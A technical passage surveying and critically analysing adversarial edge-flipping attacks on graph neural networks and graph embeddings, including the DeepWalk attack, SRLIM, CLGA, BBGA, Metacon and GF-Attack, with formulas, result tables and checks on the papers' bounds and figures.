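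Here $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the sum of all degrees. The entry $(P^r)_{uv}$ is the probability that a walk of $r$ steps from $u$ ends at $v$. The window $T$ is the maximum number of steps between two nodes on a walk for them to count as close, and $b$ is the number of random nodes that DeepWalk contrasts with each observed pair. Both $T$ and $b$ were 5 in the experiments. DeepWalk therefore reconstructs which nodes are within five steps of each other, whereas the autoencoder reconstructs only the edges.

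With $K$ dimensions, the best possible embedding keeps the $K$ largest singular values of $\hat{M}$ and loses the rest. The reconstruction error is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DW}} = \left(\sum_{p>K}s_p^2\right)^{1/2},$$

where $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values. This formula already assumes the best embedding for the altered graph, so the attacker no longer has to solve an inner training problem. The two-level problem becomes a search for the flips that increase what $K$ dimensions can't capture.

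Recomputing the singular values for every candidate flip would still take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead solve $Au = \mu Du$ once on the clean graph, which gives eigenvectors $u_y$ with eigenvalues $\mu_y$, and estimate how flipping the pair $(i,j)$ changes each eigenvalue:

$$\Delta\mu_y \approx (1-2A_{ij})\left(2u_{yi}u_{yj} - \mu_y\left(u_{yi}^2+u_{yj}^2\right)\right).$$

The estimate needs only two entries of each eigenvector. The attacker uses the new eigenvalues to calculate upper bounds on the singular values, leaving out the logarithm because no known method could handle it. The attacker then scores each candidate flip separately and makes the highest-scoring ones.

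So the attacker optimises an approximation to DeepWalk's loss, which is itself a stand-in for the damage to later tasks. The approximation matches the actual loss well, with a correlation of 0.90 at $K=32$ over 20,000 candidate flips on Cora, compared with 0.11 for a simpler version based on gradients. It is less certain that a higher DeepWalk loss means worse classification. Among the simple baselines for choosing edges, one based on node degrees raised the DeepWalk loss the most but did not harm classification the most. But Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack beat the baselines on both measures. On Polblogs, adding 6% more edges cut the classification performance of DeepWalk's embeddings by more than 23%.

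They also tested whether the damage from edge deletions alone carried over to other models, including a GCN. The next table gives the percentage change in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The baseline deletes the most central edges.

| Edges deleted | DeepWalk after the attack | GCN after the attack | GCN after the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 250 (3.1%) | −3.59 | −3.34 | −6.33 |
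| Cora, 500 (6.3%) | −5.22 | −2.33 | −0.64 |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | −7.59 | −2.21 | −0.70 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | −9.68 | −8.61 | −1.40 |

The GCN lost performance in every case, even though the attack uses no labels, no features and no GCN. But the figures for Cora are hard to trust. The baseline's first 250 deletions seem to lower the GCN's performance by 6.33%, while 500 deletions, which include the same 250, lower it by only 0.64%. The attack's own effect also shrinks when the number of deletions doubles. Either the results vary by several points between training runs or one of the figures is wrong. Bojchevski and Günnemann give no standard deviations for them. The drop of 8.61% on Citeseer is more convincing, but it required deleting almost a seventh of the edges.

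Metattack does much more damage with fewer changes. On Cora ML, which Bojchevski and Günnemann call Cora, Metattack with a 5% budget lowered a GCN's accuracy by 8 to 9 points in the 2019 and 2024 tests. Part of the gap is due to the ban on insertions, which make up most of Metattack's flips, and the two experiments use different performance measures. Even so, an attacker who has the training labels would have little reason to choose the DeepWalk loss.

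Bojchevski and Günnemann replace the reconstruction loss with a classification margin when they want a particular node misclassified. They call the overall embedding loss "suboptimal" for an attack on a specific node or task. Instead, they train a classifier on the clean embeddings, estimate how each flip would move the target's embedding, and choose the flips that leave the smallest margin. With a budget of the node's degree plus three flips, this attack caused 78% of the nodes on Cora to be misclassified, compared with 34% for random flips.

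### Preserving distances in the surrogate model

In one experiment, adding a reconstruction term to the surrogate's training loss gave better results than the link loss did. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), from the group behind GraD and AtkSE, argue in *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* that a surrogate trained only to classify places each node near the centre of its class and loses information about how nodes relate to each other in the graph. Two training runs can then produce different layouts, and the gradients reflect quirks of one layout that the victim is unlikely to share.

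Their method, SRLIM, adds a term that makes distances in the embeddings resemble distances in the graph:

1. Find the shortest path between each pair of nodes, where the length of each edge comes from the cosine similarity of the features at its two ends. Give unconnected pairs a very large distance.
2. Rescale the distances around each node, so that outliers and uneven neighbourhoods don't dominate, and convert them into similarities between 0 and 1.
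3. Do the same with the surrogate model's embeddings in place of the features.
4. Penalise the difference between the two similarities.

If $\alpha$ is a pair's similarity in the original data and $\beta$ its similarity in the embeddings, the penalty is

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

Training can't change $\alpha$, so minimising this is the same as minimising $-\alpha\ln\beta-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\beta)$. This is the link reconstruction loss without the weight $w$, and with a graded target $\alpha$ instead of the 0 or 1 from the adjacency matrix. Liu and colleagues apply it to small batches of nodes to save computation, and reshuffle the batches after each pass through the data.

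Graded targets could reduce the conflict with classification. Two papers on the same topic may both cite a third paper without citing each other. The ordinary link loss gives this pair a target of 0 and pushes their embeddings apart. SRLIM can give the pair a target well above 0 because the path through the third paper is short. It may also give linked papers on different topics a lower target than linked papers on the same topic, if edges between dissimilar papers count as longer.

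Liu and colleagues combined this surrogate model with the edge-selection procedure of EpoAtk, an earlier attack that explores several candidate flips instead of simply choosing the one with the largest gradient. The difference between the EpoAtk and SRLIM results is therefore the best measure of what the new term contributes. The table gives the percentage of nodes that the victim misclassified after an attack on 5% of the edges, so a higher number means a stronger attack. The surrogate model was always a GCN. ChebNet is a GNN that combines neighbours differently.

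| Victim and graph | Clean | Meta-Self | EpoAtk | SRLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Citeseer | 32.2 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| GCN, Cora | 18.9 | 26.8 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| GCN, Cora ML | 17.7 | 21.9 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| ChebNet, Citeseer | 31.5 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| ChebNet, Cora | 20.6 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 25.1 |
| ChebNet, Cora ML | 18.2 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 19.6 |

Against GCN victims, SRLIM beat EpoAtk on all three graphs at budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%, by 0.3 to 2.5 points and by 1 point on average. Against ChebNet the average gain was 0.4 points, with one tie and one small loss among the nine comparisons. The smaller gain against ChebNet is a little surprising, because SRLIM was meant to help attacks transfer to unknown models. Each figure is a mean over 20 runs, excluding the highest and lowest, but Liu and colleagues report no standard deviations, so the smaller differences may be noise. The consistent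 results against GCNs make a small real gain likely.

EpoAtk did much worse when Yoon and colleagues ran its published code in 2024. It lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by only 0.7 points at the same 5% budget, compared with 10.7 points in the 2022 experiments. The two studies used different splits and versions of the graph, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. Yoon and colleagues didn't test SRLIM, so it isn't clear whether SRLIM's extra term would still help in their setup, or when added to plain Metattack.

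The gain may also come from SRLIM making the surrogate model more stable, regardless of what it preserves about the graph. Liu and colleagues plotted the embeddings from different random starting weights and found that they looked much more alike with SRLIM than with an ordinary GCN. Random starting weights were one of the sources of gradient error that AtkSE later addressed. Replacing the graph distances with arbitrary fixed targets could test this explanation, because those targets would also stabilise the embeddings but carry no information about the graph.

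The results of SRLIM and the experiment with the ordinary link loss are different but not contradictory, because the two also differ in their targets, use of features, edge weighting and method of choosing flips, any of which could explain the results. Together they suggest that what the surrogate model has to reconstruct matters more than whether it is trained on reconstruction at all.

### When link prediction is the real target

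Many attacks on graph autoencoders do not target node classification. Chen and colleagues wanted to change the prediction for one link, for example to hide a sensitive relationship from a link-prediction system. Their iterative gradient attack (IGA) trains an autoencoder on the clean graph and computes the link loss for the target pair alone. It then flips the edge with the largest usable gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The budget is the number of links that touch the target link.

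In the 2018 experiments, IGA changed the autoencoder's prediction for 56% of the target links in a network of scientific co-authors, 70% in a network of yeast proteins and 53% in a Facebook network. A version that computed the gradient only once changed 25%, 37% and 15%. The same altered graphs were even more effective against simpler predictors, and one that scores each pair of nodes by its number of common neighbours failed on every target in all three networks.

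*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to poisoning. The victim model is a variational graph autoencoder, which represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector. It is trained to reconstruct accurately while keeping these distributions close to a simple reference distribution. The attacker trains a surrogate model with the weighted link loss, sums the attack loss on the target link over all training epochs, and differentiates the total with respect to the graph. This gives a meta-gradient, as in Metattack, but the attacker computes it only once and then makes all the flips.

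With a 5% budget, the attack made the victim predict a nonexistent link in all 20 attempts on Cora and on Citeseer, and in 18 of 20 on PubMed. A baseline built on Metattack succeeded in 14, 14 and 13 attempts respectively. Suppressing a real link was harder. The attack succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts on each graph, only one or two more than the baseline, too small a difference to mean much.

The link loss does well in these attacks because it measures link prediction performance, which the attacker wants to reduce. These attacks are evidence that attackers can disrupt link prediction, but neither paper measures whether the altered graphs also harm a node classifier. To show that link prediction can stand in for classification, an experiment would have to use the link loss to choose which edges to change and then count the misclassified nodes.

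Some systems use both link prediction and node classification, and an attacker can exploit the first to attack the second. *LiSA* (Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka, 2025) considers a platform that classifies its users and recommends new connections to them. The attacker adds a group of fake accounts with no links to real users, designed so that the recommender suggests connecting to them. When users accept these suggestions, the new links reduce the classifier's accuracy. The attack must both fool the recommender and create links that mislead the classifier, so LiSA uses a surrogate model for each task and optimises both goals together.

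## Can a contrastive loss replace the missing labels?

Unlike link prediction, which takes its training signal from the edges, contrastive learning takes it from the nodes themselves and uses no class labels. It makes two copies of the graph, called views, and randomly removes some edges and features from each. The model then learns to give each node similar embeddings in both views and to keep the embeddings of different nodes apart.

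Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, use a common form of the loss. Let $e_i^1$ and $e_i^2$ be the embeddings of node $i$ in the two views, and let $s$ be their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. For node $i$ in the first view, the loss is

$$\ell(e_i^1,e_i^2) = -\ln\frac{e^{s(e_i^1,e_i^2)/\tau}}{e^{s(e_i^1,e_i^2)/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}\left(e^{s(e_i^1,e_j^1)/\tau}+e^{s(e_i^1,e_j^2)/\tau}\right)}.$$

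The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Zhang and colleagues add the same expression with the views swapped, then sum over all nodes. The total is low when every node resembles its own copy much more than it resembles any other node.

Suppose a graph has two nodes and $\tau = 0.4$. If a node has a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy and 0.1 to the other node in both views, its loss is 0.24. An attacker then links the two nodes, which blends their features and raises the similarity between them to 0.8. The loss rises to 0.94. The new edge makes the nodes harder to classify if they belong to different classes, but probably does no harm if they belong to the same class. The contrastive loss rises by the same amount in both cases because it treats every other node as different. With seven equal classes, about six in seven pairs of nodes belong to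 different classes, so the loss is still a rough guide to damage.

Because a contrastive loss does not depend on labels, defenders can use it too. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) presents CoLAT, which uses contrastive learning to detect labels that an attacker has corrupted.

An attacker can use a contrastive loss at either level of the two-level problem. CLGA, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, maximises it as the attack loss and uses no labels. Metacon, the 2024 attack by Yoon and colleagues, adds it to the surrogate training loss but still ranks edges by cross-entropy, so it needs some labels.

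### CLGA: contrastive loss as the attack loss

CLGA is a poisoning attack that changes only edges. It works as follows:

1. Train a contrastive model on the current graph. Zhang and colleagues use GCA, whose encoder is a two-layer GCN.
2. Make several random pairs of views. For each pair, compute the contrastive loss and differentiate it with respect to both adjacency matrices.
3. Add up all these gradients.
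4. Flip the pair of nodes with the largest absolute gradient, provided that the flip should raise the loss. Never flip that pair again. Return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 deals with a side effect of the random views. If an edge is present in one view but missing from the other, the mismatch can produce a large gradient in each view, even if the edge matters little in the original graph. The two gradients tend to have opposite signs, so adding them cancels most of the effect.

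Zhang and colleagues describe CLGA as using meta-gradients, but their formulas hold the trained weights fixed and so omit an edge's effect on training. This omission would be serious in Metattack, where that effect accounts for much of the damage, but it matters little for CLGA's contrastive loss. The omitted term contains the factor $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$, the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the weights. CLGA uses the same loss for the attack and for training, so this gradient is zero once training has converged, and the omitted term is zero too. However, an edge could still shift a classifier's weights in a harmful direction, and CLGA has no term that measures this.

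The attack is slow because it retrains the model after every flip, about 260 times for a 5% budget on Cora. It also stores a gradient for every pair of nodes. Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping several edges per round, stopping training early, or considering only some of the nodes, though this weakens the attack somewhat.

### CLGA's results depend on the victim

The victim in the main 2022 experiments was also GCA. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the altered graph, then used its embeddings for node classification and link prediction. The next table gives their results with a 5% budget. Throughout the table, lower numbers mean a stronger attack. AUC is the probability that the model scores a real link above an absent one. MinMax is a variant of PGD for victims that retrain, and the "DeepWalk attack" comes from Bojchevski and Günnemann.

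| Attack | Uses labels | Accuracy, Cora | Accuracy, Citeseer | Accuracy, Polblogs | Link AUC, Cora | Link AUC, Citeseer | Link AUC, Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | yes | 69.3% | 39.9% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| PGD | yes | 75.9% | 62.0% | 80.1% | 90.7% | 92.5% | 85.8% |
| MinMax | yes | 72.2% | 52.5% | 79.1% | 90.0% | 88.9% | – |
| DICE | yes | 76.4% | 57.7% | 78.5% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 84.5% |
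| DeepWalk attack | no | 77.1% | 64.5% | 80.4% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 85.4% |
| CLGA | no | 71.9% | 59.1% | 79.4% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 86.0% |

The missing figure is probably due to a copying error, since MinMax's published link-prediction results on Polblogs are identical to those on Citeseer at all three budgets.

CLGA clearly beat the other label-free attack at classification, and on Cora it also beat every label-based attack except Metattack. But on Citeseer, Metattack left accuracy 19 points lower than CLGA did, and DICE, which uses the true classes but otherwise flips edges at random, also did slightly more damage than CLGA. CLGA did better on link prediction, where it left AUC within 0.8 points of Metattack's result at every budget on all three graphs. Zhang and colleagues give no results for the clean graphs, so we can rank the attacks but can't tell how much each one lowered accuracy or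 AUC.

Yoon and colleagues got a much weaker result when they ran CLGA's published code against a GCN. With a 5% budget on Cora, CLGA lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 81.2%, about a third of the drop caused by Metattack, which lowered it to 76.9%.

The two papers report similar gaps between the attacks when the victim is the same. Zhang and colleagues also tested their altered Cora graphs on a GCN, which scored 77.7% after CLGA and 73.0% after Metattack. This 4.7-point gap is close to the 4.3 points in the later paper. With GCA as the victim, the gap was only 2.6 points. The absolute accuracies differ between the papers, probably because Yoon and colleagues used only the largest connected component of Cora and labelled 10% of its nodes, while Zhang and colleagues used the whole graph and the standard split, with about 5% labelled.

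On Polblogs, the comparison depends even more on the victim model. Against GCA, CLGA was slightly stronger than Metattack at all three budgets. Against a GCN in the 2024 tests, Metattack was stronger, leaving 76.6% accuracy compared with CLGA's 88.2%. CLGA has an advantage against GCA because it attacks the loss that GCA trains on and uses GCA as its surrogate model, whereas Metattack had to transfer from a GCN. Polblogs also has no node features, so Zhang and colleagues gave each node 32 random ones, which may have affected the result.

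A larger budget didn't help CLGA much against the GCN on Cora. Raising the budget from 1% to 10% of the edges lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 76.9% under CLGA, and from 78.3% to 63.3% under Metattack. The contrastive loss seems to be useful for finding a few harmful edges, but not many more. Against DeepWalk, CLGA almost matched the attack designed for that model. With a 5% budget, accuracy was 64.6% under CLGA and 64.4% under the DeepWalk attack.

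### BBGA: labels from clustering

A more direct way to replace missing labels is to guess them by clustering. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021) assumes that the attacker sees the graph and features but no classes, and doesn't know which nodes the victim trains on. Its attack, BBGA, uses spectral clustering, which groups nodes by analysing a matrix of similarities between them, and uses the group numbers as pseudo-labels in a version of Metattack.

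BBGA splits the nodes into five parts, trains a linear GCN on each part in turn, and scores every possible edge flip by the meta-gradient of cross-entropy on the other four parts. It adds up the five scores for each flip and discards flips whose scores vary too much between parts, because those flips probably depend on one particular choice of training nodes. It then makes the flip with the highest total. BBGA also does not link nodes whose features overlap too little, since simple defences remove such edges.

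Zhan and Pei tested BBGA with budgets from 20% to 80%, far above the usual 5%. At 20% on Cora, a GCN misclassified 23.9% of nodes after BBGA, 22.6% after Metattack with the same clustering labels, and 21.3% after random insertions. At 80%, the figures were 37.1%, 32.7% and 32.7%. BBGA's advantage was larger on Cora ML, where it caused 45.1% errors at a 40% budget and Metattack caused 36.8%. But at the 5% budget that Yoon and colleagues used, a GCN had 82.7% accuracy on Cora after BBGA, the same as after random flips.

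Poor clusters may not be the main problem. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that also uses clustering labels, but to find suspicious edges. On Cora after a 25% Metattack, defended accuracy stayed between 79.9% and 81.3% whether the defender chose 2 clusters or 30. Rough labels are evidently good enough to find suspicious edges. An attacker needs to know more than which edges look suspicious, because the damage also depends on how the victim will train.

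In another experiment, Zhan and Pei gave Metattack the real training labels and a 20% budget on Cora, and the victim's accuracy fell to 55.9%. When they trained the victim on the validation nodes instead, it scored 80.5% on the same attacked graph. An attacker without labels therefore lacks both the nodes' classes and the list of nodes that the victim learns from. Clustering and contrastive learning can partly make up for the missing classes but can't supply the list.

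### Metacon: contrastive loss as a training loss

Metacon assumes a gray-box attacker who has the training labels. It replaces the link loss in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{link}}$ with a contrastive loss, which, like the link loss, brings the unlabelled nodes into the surrogate model's training. The attack otherwise proceeds like Metattack.

The first version, Metacon-S, compares samples, meaning nodes. One view is the original graph and the other is a copy with some edges dropped. Let $p_u$ and $\hat{p}_u$ be the class probabilities for node $u$ in the two views. Its loss is

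$$\ell_{\mathrm{S}}(u) = \ln\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k\neq u}\left[e^{s(p_u,\hat{p}_k)}+e^{s(\hat{p}_u,\hat{p}_k)}\right]}{e^{s(p_u,\hat{p}_u)}}\right).$$

Apart from the rearrangement, this resembles CLGA's formula, but it has no temperature and compares class probabilities instead of embeddings. Yoon and colleagues sum it over only the unlabelled nodes because they found that including the labelled ones took more computation without making the attack stronger.

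Comparing every node with every other node takes a lot of memory. The second version, Metacon-D, avoids this by comparing dimensions, which here are the classes. If $P$ and $\hat{P}$ are the matrices of probabilities for all $n$ nodes in the two views, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u\left\|p_u-\hat{p}_u\right\|^2+\mu_1\big(v(P)+v(\hat{P})\big)+\mu_2\big(c(P)+c(\hat{P})\big).$$

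The first term pulls the two predictions for each node together. It is zero if the model makes the same prediction for every node, so $v$ penalises any class whose probability varies too little across the graph. Yoon and colleagues set the target for this variance at 1, but the variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so the penalty is never zero. The term $c$ penalises covariance between the probabilities of different classes.

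With $K$ classes, the complexity of Metacon-D grows with $nK^2$ instead of $n^2$. On Cora, $K^2$ is 49 and $n$ is 2,485. Choosing one edge there took 5.5 GB of memory with Metattack, 22.4 GB with Metacon-S and 6.3 GB with Metacon-D. (Yoon and colleagues measured memory, though they treat these ratios as differences in running time too.) On Reddit, which has 231,443 nodes, Metacon-S ran out of memory even though the attack worked on pieces of at most 3,000 nodes. Metacon-D ran, and with 0.05% of the edges flipped, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 95.17% to 94.94%, compared with 95.04% for Metattack.

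### Does the contrastive loss bound cross-entropy?

Yoon and colleagues chose the contrastive loss over link reconstruction because they believe its objective matches the victim model's. They base this on a theorem that the Metacon-S loss is an upper bound on cross-entropy. The theorem assumes that the GCN layers have no nonlinear activation, that the two views give the same mean probabilities, and that the classes are balanced. They conclude that minimising the contrastive loss approximately minimises cross-entropy. They extend this conclusion to Metacon-D by citing an earlier result that the two kinds of contrastive loss are equivalent after normalising the rows and columns.

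They don't report how tight the bound is, but a short calculation from their formula gives an answer. Probabilities are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two probability vectors lies between 0 and 1. The denominator in the Metacon-S loss is then at most $e$, and each of the $2(n-1)$ terms in the sum above it is at least 1. For any model on Cora,

$$\ell_{\mathrm{S}}(u) \ \geq\ \ln\left(1+\frac{2(n-1)}{e}\right) \approx 7.5.$$

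A model that gives all seven classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. Even if the contrastive loss reached its lowest conceivable value, the bound would guarantee only a cross-entropy below 7.5, which is far worse than guessing.

The bound can't hold for every model, either. By the same reasoning, the contrastive loss on Cora never exceeds about 9.5, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. A model that gives every true class a probability of one in 100,000 has a cross-entropy of 11.5, and the three assumptions allow such a model. The theorem must need another condition or a narrower definition of cross-entropy than usual.

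The next table, also calculated from the formula, shows what the loss rewards. The calculation assumes that Cora's seven classes are the same size and that both views give the same predictions.

| Predictions | Contrastive loss per node | Cross-entropy per node |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for every class | 8.51 | 1.95 |
| Confident and correct | 7.73 | near 0 |
| Confident, but with the class names swapped around | 7.73 | very high |
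| Confident, in seven equal groups unrelated to topic | 7.73 | very high |

The loss favours a clear division into groups, whether or not the groups match the real classes. In Metacon, that match has to come from other parts of the method. The labelled nodes identify each group's class, and the GCN's averaging tends to put linked nodes in the same group. This is a plausible reason why the contrastive loss would help on a homophilic graph, and it doesn't depend on the bound.

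Link reconstruction would pass the same test. If the link loss used these probability vectors, every unlinked pair would add at least $\ln 2$, because inner products of probabilities can't be negative. On Cora, this adds up to more than 1,700 per node, which exceeds the cross-entropy of any realistic model. Yet Yoon and colleagues reject the link loss because they think its goal differs from that of classification. Satisfying such a loose bound therefore doesn't show that a loss is aligned with classification.

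A general connection between contrastive and supervised losses has better theoretical support. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) treats learning without labels as an approximation to learning with them, and derives a loss close to the usual contrastive ones. But that result is about learning good representations. An attacker also needs the surrogate model to rank edges by the damage they would do to the victim, and a model that classifies well could still rank them badly.

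### How much Metacon adds

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Yoon and colleagues trained a GCN after each attack had flipped 5% of the edges, and the table gives its accuracy.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 73.9% | 95.0% | 85.3% |
| Random flips | 82.7% | 73.3% | 91.6% | 84.0% |
| BBGA | 82.7% | 73.4% | 87.7% | 84.9% |
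| CLGA | 81.2% | 72.4% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| Metattack | 76.9% | 65.9% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| Metacon-S | 75.4% | 64.1% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| Metacon-D | 75.3% | 63.9% | 75.2% | 75.7% |

Both versions of Metacon beat Metattack on every graph, and the version that needs less computation was about as strong as the other. The two attacks without labels were much weaker, and on Cora ML they did less damage than random flips.

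Metacon's advantage over Metattack is small, and each figure is a mean of only five runs. Compared with its standard error, the test used earlier for the link loss, the gain is clear on Polblogs, at more than four times the error for Metacon-S and about four times for Metacon-D. It is borderline on Cora and Citeseer, at 2.1 to 2.9 times, and on Cora ML the difference could easily be noise. Polblogs is also the graph where GraD, which changes only the attack loss, did just as well, leaving accuracy at 75.1%.

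Tuning may also have helped. Besides $\lambda$, Yoon and colleagues searched up to 11 edge-dropping rates for Metacon, and further settings for Metacon-D, while the rival attacks ran with their published settings. If they chose the settings and reported the results from the same runs, the best of so many combinations would look somewhat stronger than it really is. But Metacon beat Metattack across a range of $\lambda$ values and dropping rates on both Cora and Citeseer, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Rerunning the chosen settings on new random splits would show how much of it is due to luck.

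### Later attacks without true labels

*VGFL-SA* (Chen and Zhou, 2025) applies CLGA's idea to vertical federated learning, where several organisations hold different edges and features for the same nodes. Each organisation trains a GNN on its own data and sends the embeddings to a central server, which makes the predictions. An attacker who controls one organisation's data may well have no labels, because the organisations don't share them.

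Like CLGA, VGFL-SA maximises a contrastive loss and sums the gradients from two views before choosing an edge, but it makes the views differently. It adds or removes each edge with a probability that depends on the degrees of its endpoints, and it shuffles features between nodes instead of deleting them. Shuffling avoids creating combinations of features that no real node has.

Chen and Zhou tested the attack with five organisations, two of them poisoned, and a 10% budget. With GCNs on Cora, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 59.9%, compared with 64.4% for random flips and 58.1% for Metattack. On PubMed it fell from 67.2% to 61.8%, one point higher than under Metattack. Making both kinds of alteration fully random weakened the attack by 1.6 points on Cora and 1.7 on PubMed, so the design of the views seems to matter.

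VGFL-SA comes closer to Metattack here than CLGA did in the 2024 comparison, but that may be because of the test setting. DICE reduced accuracy on Cora to 58.3%, almost the same as Metattack, so choosing edges carefully seems to have helped little in this test. Chen and Zhou didn't test CLGA, and they report no standard deviations. Some of their figures also conflict. For example, the text gives an accuracy of 56.7% after the attack for another type of GNN on Cora, but the table gives 60.1%.

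MetaDist, the 2026 attack from *Surrogate as Teacher*, goes back to pseudo-labels and tries to improve them. After each flip, the teacher model takes one small training step using the student's gradient. This keeps its soft labels up to date without making it identical to the student. If $p_{ic}$ and $q_{ic}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities that node $i$ belongs to class $c$, the attacker maximises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence,

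$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}_U|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{V}_U}\sum_c q_{ic}\ln\frac{q_{ic}}{p_{ic}}.$$

Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.9. Before averaging over nodes, the weight on the node is zero when the student also gives that class a probability of 0.9. The weight is 0.55 when the student's probability is 0.5, peaks at about 0.64 when it is near 0.35, and falls to 0.07 when it is 0.01. The attacker therefore keeps targeting a node for a while after the student's prediction changes, then shifts to other nodes, much as with the tanh margin. *Surrogate as Teacher* reports stronger attacks than a range of earlier methods on four graphs. But MetaDist still needs the victim's training labels, unlike CLGA, BBGA and VGFL-SA.

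## Can the attacker target the graph's spectrum or embeddings without choosing a task?

CLGA needs no labels, but it works best against victims that train on a contrastive loss. An attacker who knows neither the victim's training loss nor its task can instead look for the edge flips that most change what any GNN computes from the graph. Some attacks measure this change in the graph's eigenvalues, and others measure it in the node embeddings.

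### The graph as a filter

Without the ReLU, each GCN layer multiplies the features by a normalised adjacency matrix and then by the weights. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but the graph alone determines the matrix. Take $S = D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Because $S$ is symmetric, it has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors $u_i$ of length one, with $Su_i = \lambda_i u_i$. Any column of features $x$ is a weighted sum of these eigenvectors, so multiplying by $S$ a total of $K$ times gives

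$$S^K x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i^K \left(u_i^{\top}x\right)u_i.$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern over the nodes, and its eigenvalue, which lies between −1 and 1, determines how much of the pattern remains. Patterns with eigenvalues near 1 change little between neighbouring nodes, while those with eigenvalues near −1 change sign across most edges.

A GCN adds self-loops before normalising, which suppresses the sign-changing patterns. Suppose two linked nodes have features 3 and 1. Every entry of the GCN's matrix $\hat{A}$ is then ½, and its eigenvalue is 1 for the pattern (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). The features are twice the first pattern plus the second, so one multiplication leaves (2, 2). This keeps the neighbours' average and removes their difference, which is why people call it smoothing.

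The normalised Laplacian $L = I - S$ has the same eigenvectors as $S$, with eigenvalues $\nu_i = 1-\lambda_i$ between 0 and 2. The smoothest patterns therefore have the smallest Laplacian eigenvalues. The full set of eigenvalues is the graph's spectrum.

### GF-Attack and what a low-rank approximation leaves out

In *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019) based an attack on this view, called GF-Attack (for "graph filter"). The attacker sees the graph and the features, but no labels, predictions or weights. They write the victim as $\sigma(h(S)X\Theta)$, where $\sigma$ is an activation function, $\Theta$ contains the unknown weights and $h$ is a polynomial. For a GCN with $K$ layers they use $h(S) = (S+I)^K$, which has eigenvalues $(\lambda_i+1)^K$. GF-Attack is designed to damage $h(S)X$.

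Damage needs a definition, since there is no task to measure it by. Earlier work had found that trained embeddings are close to low-rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of their content. Chang and colleagues therefore measure how much of the filtered features the best approximation with $T$ patterns misses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GF}} = \left\|h(S')X - h(S')_T X\right\|_F^2 = \Big\|\sum_{i>T} h(\lambda'_i)\,u_i u_i^{\top}X\Big\|_F^2 \ \leq\ \sum_{i>T} h(\lambda'_i)^2 \cdot \sum_{i>T}\left\|u_i^{\top}X\right\|^2.$$

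Primes mark the altered graph, and the eigenvalues run from largest to smallest. The attacker maximises the upper bound on the right. In the experiments the sums covered the 128 smallest eigenvalues. With $K=2$, each of these eigenvalues contributes $(\lambda'_i+1)^4$, so the attacker gains by raising them. The GCN then keeps more of the sharp differences between neighbours that it normally removes.

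Chang and colleagues estimate the new eigenvalues in the same way as the DeepWalk attack of Bojchevski and Günnemann. They score every possible flip at the target node and make the one that most changes the spectrum of the whole graph. The target's identity limits the candidate flips but doesn't enter the loss.

The bound is a questionable substitute for the loss because the two can rank flips differently. Since the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the loss equals $\sum_{i>T} h(\lambda'_i)^2\|u_i^{\top}X\|^2$ exactly. The loss multiplies each squared filter eigenvalue by the features' weight on the same pattern and then adds the products, whereas the bound adds the eigenvalues and weights separately and then multiplies the two sums. If the 128 patterns contributed equally, the bound would be 128 times the loss. In *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge*,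 an extended version of the paper, Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) argue that the bound and the loss rise and fall together when the eigenvalues in the sum all have the same sign. That holds when only one eigenvalue changes, but a flip usually changes many. Suppose two patterns lie outside the approximation, and the features have weights of 10 and 1 on them. One flip gives squared filter eigenvalues of 4 and 0, and another gives 3 and 3. The loss is higher for the first flip (40 against 33), but the bound is higher for the second (66 against 44).

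The extended version also takes the eigenvectors in the second factor from the clean graph. That factor therefore has the same value for every flip, and the features do not affect the ranking. The paper nevertheless presents the use of features as an advantage over the DeepWalk attack.

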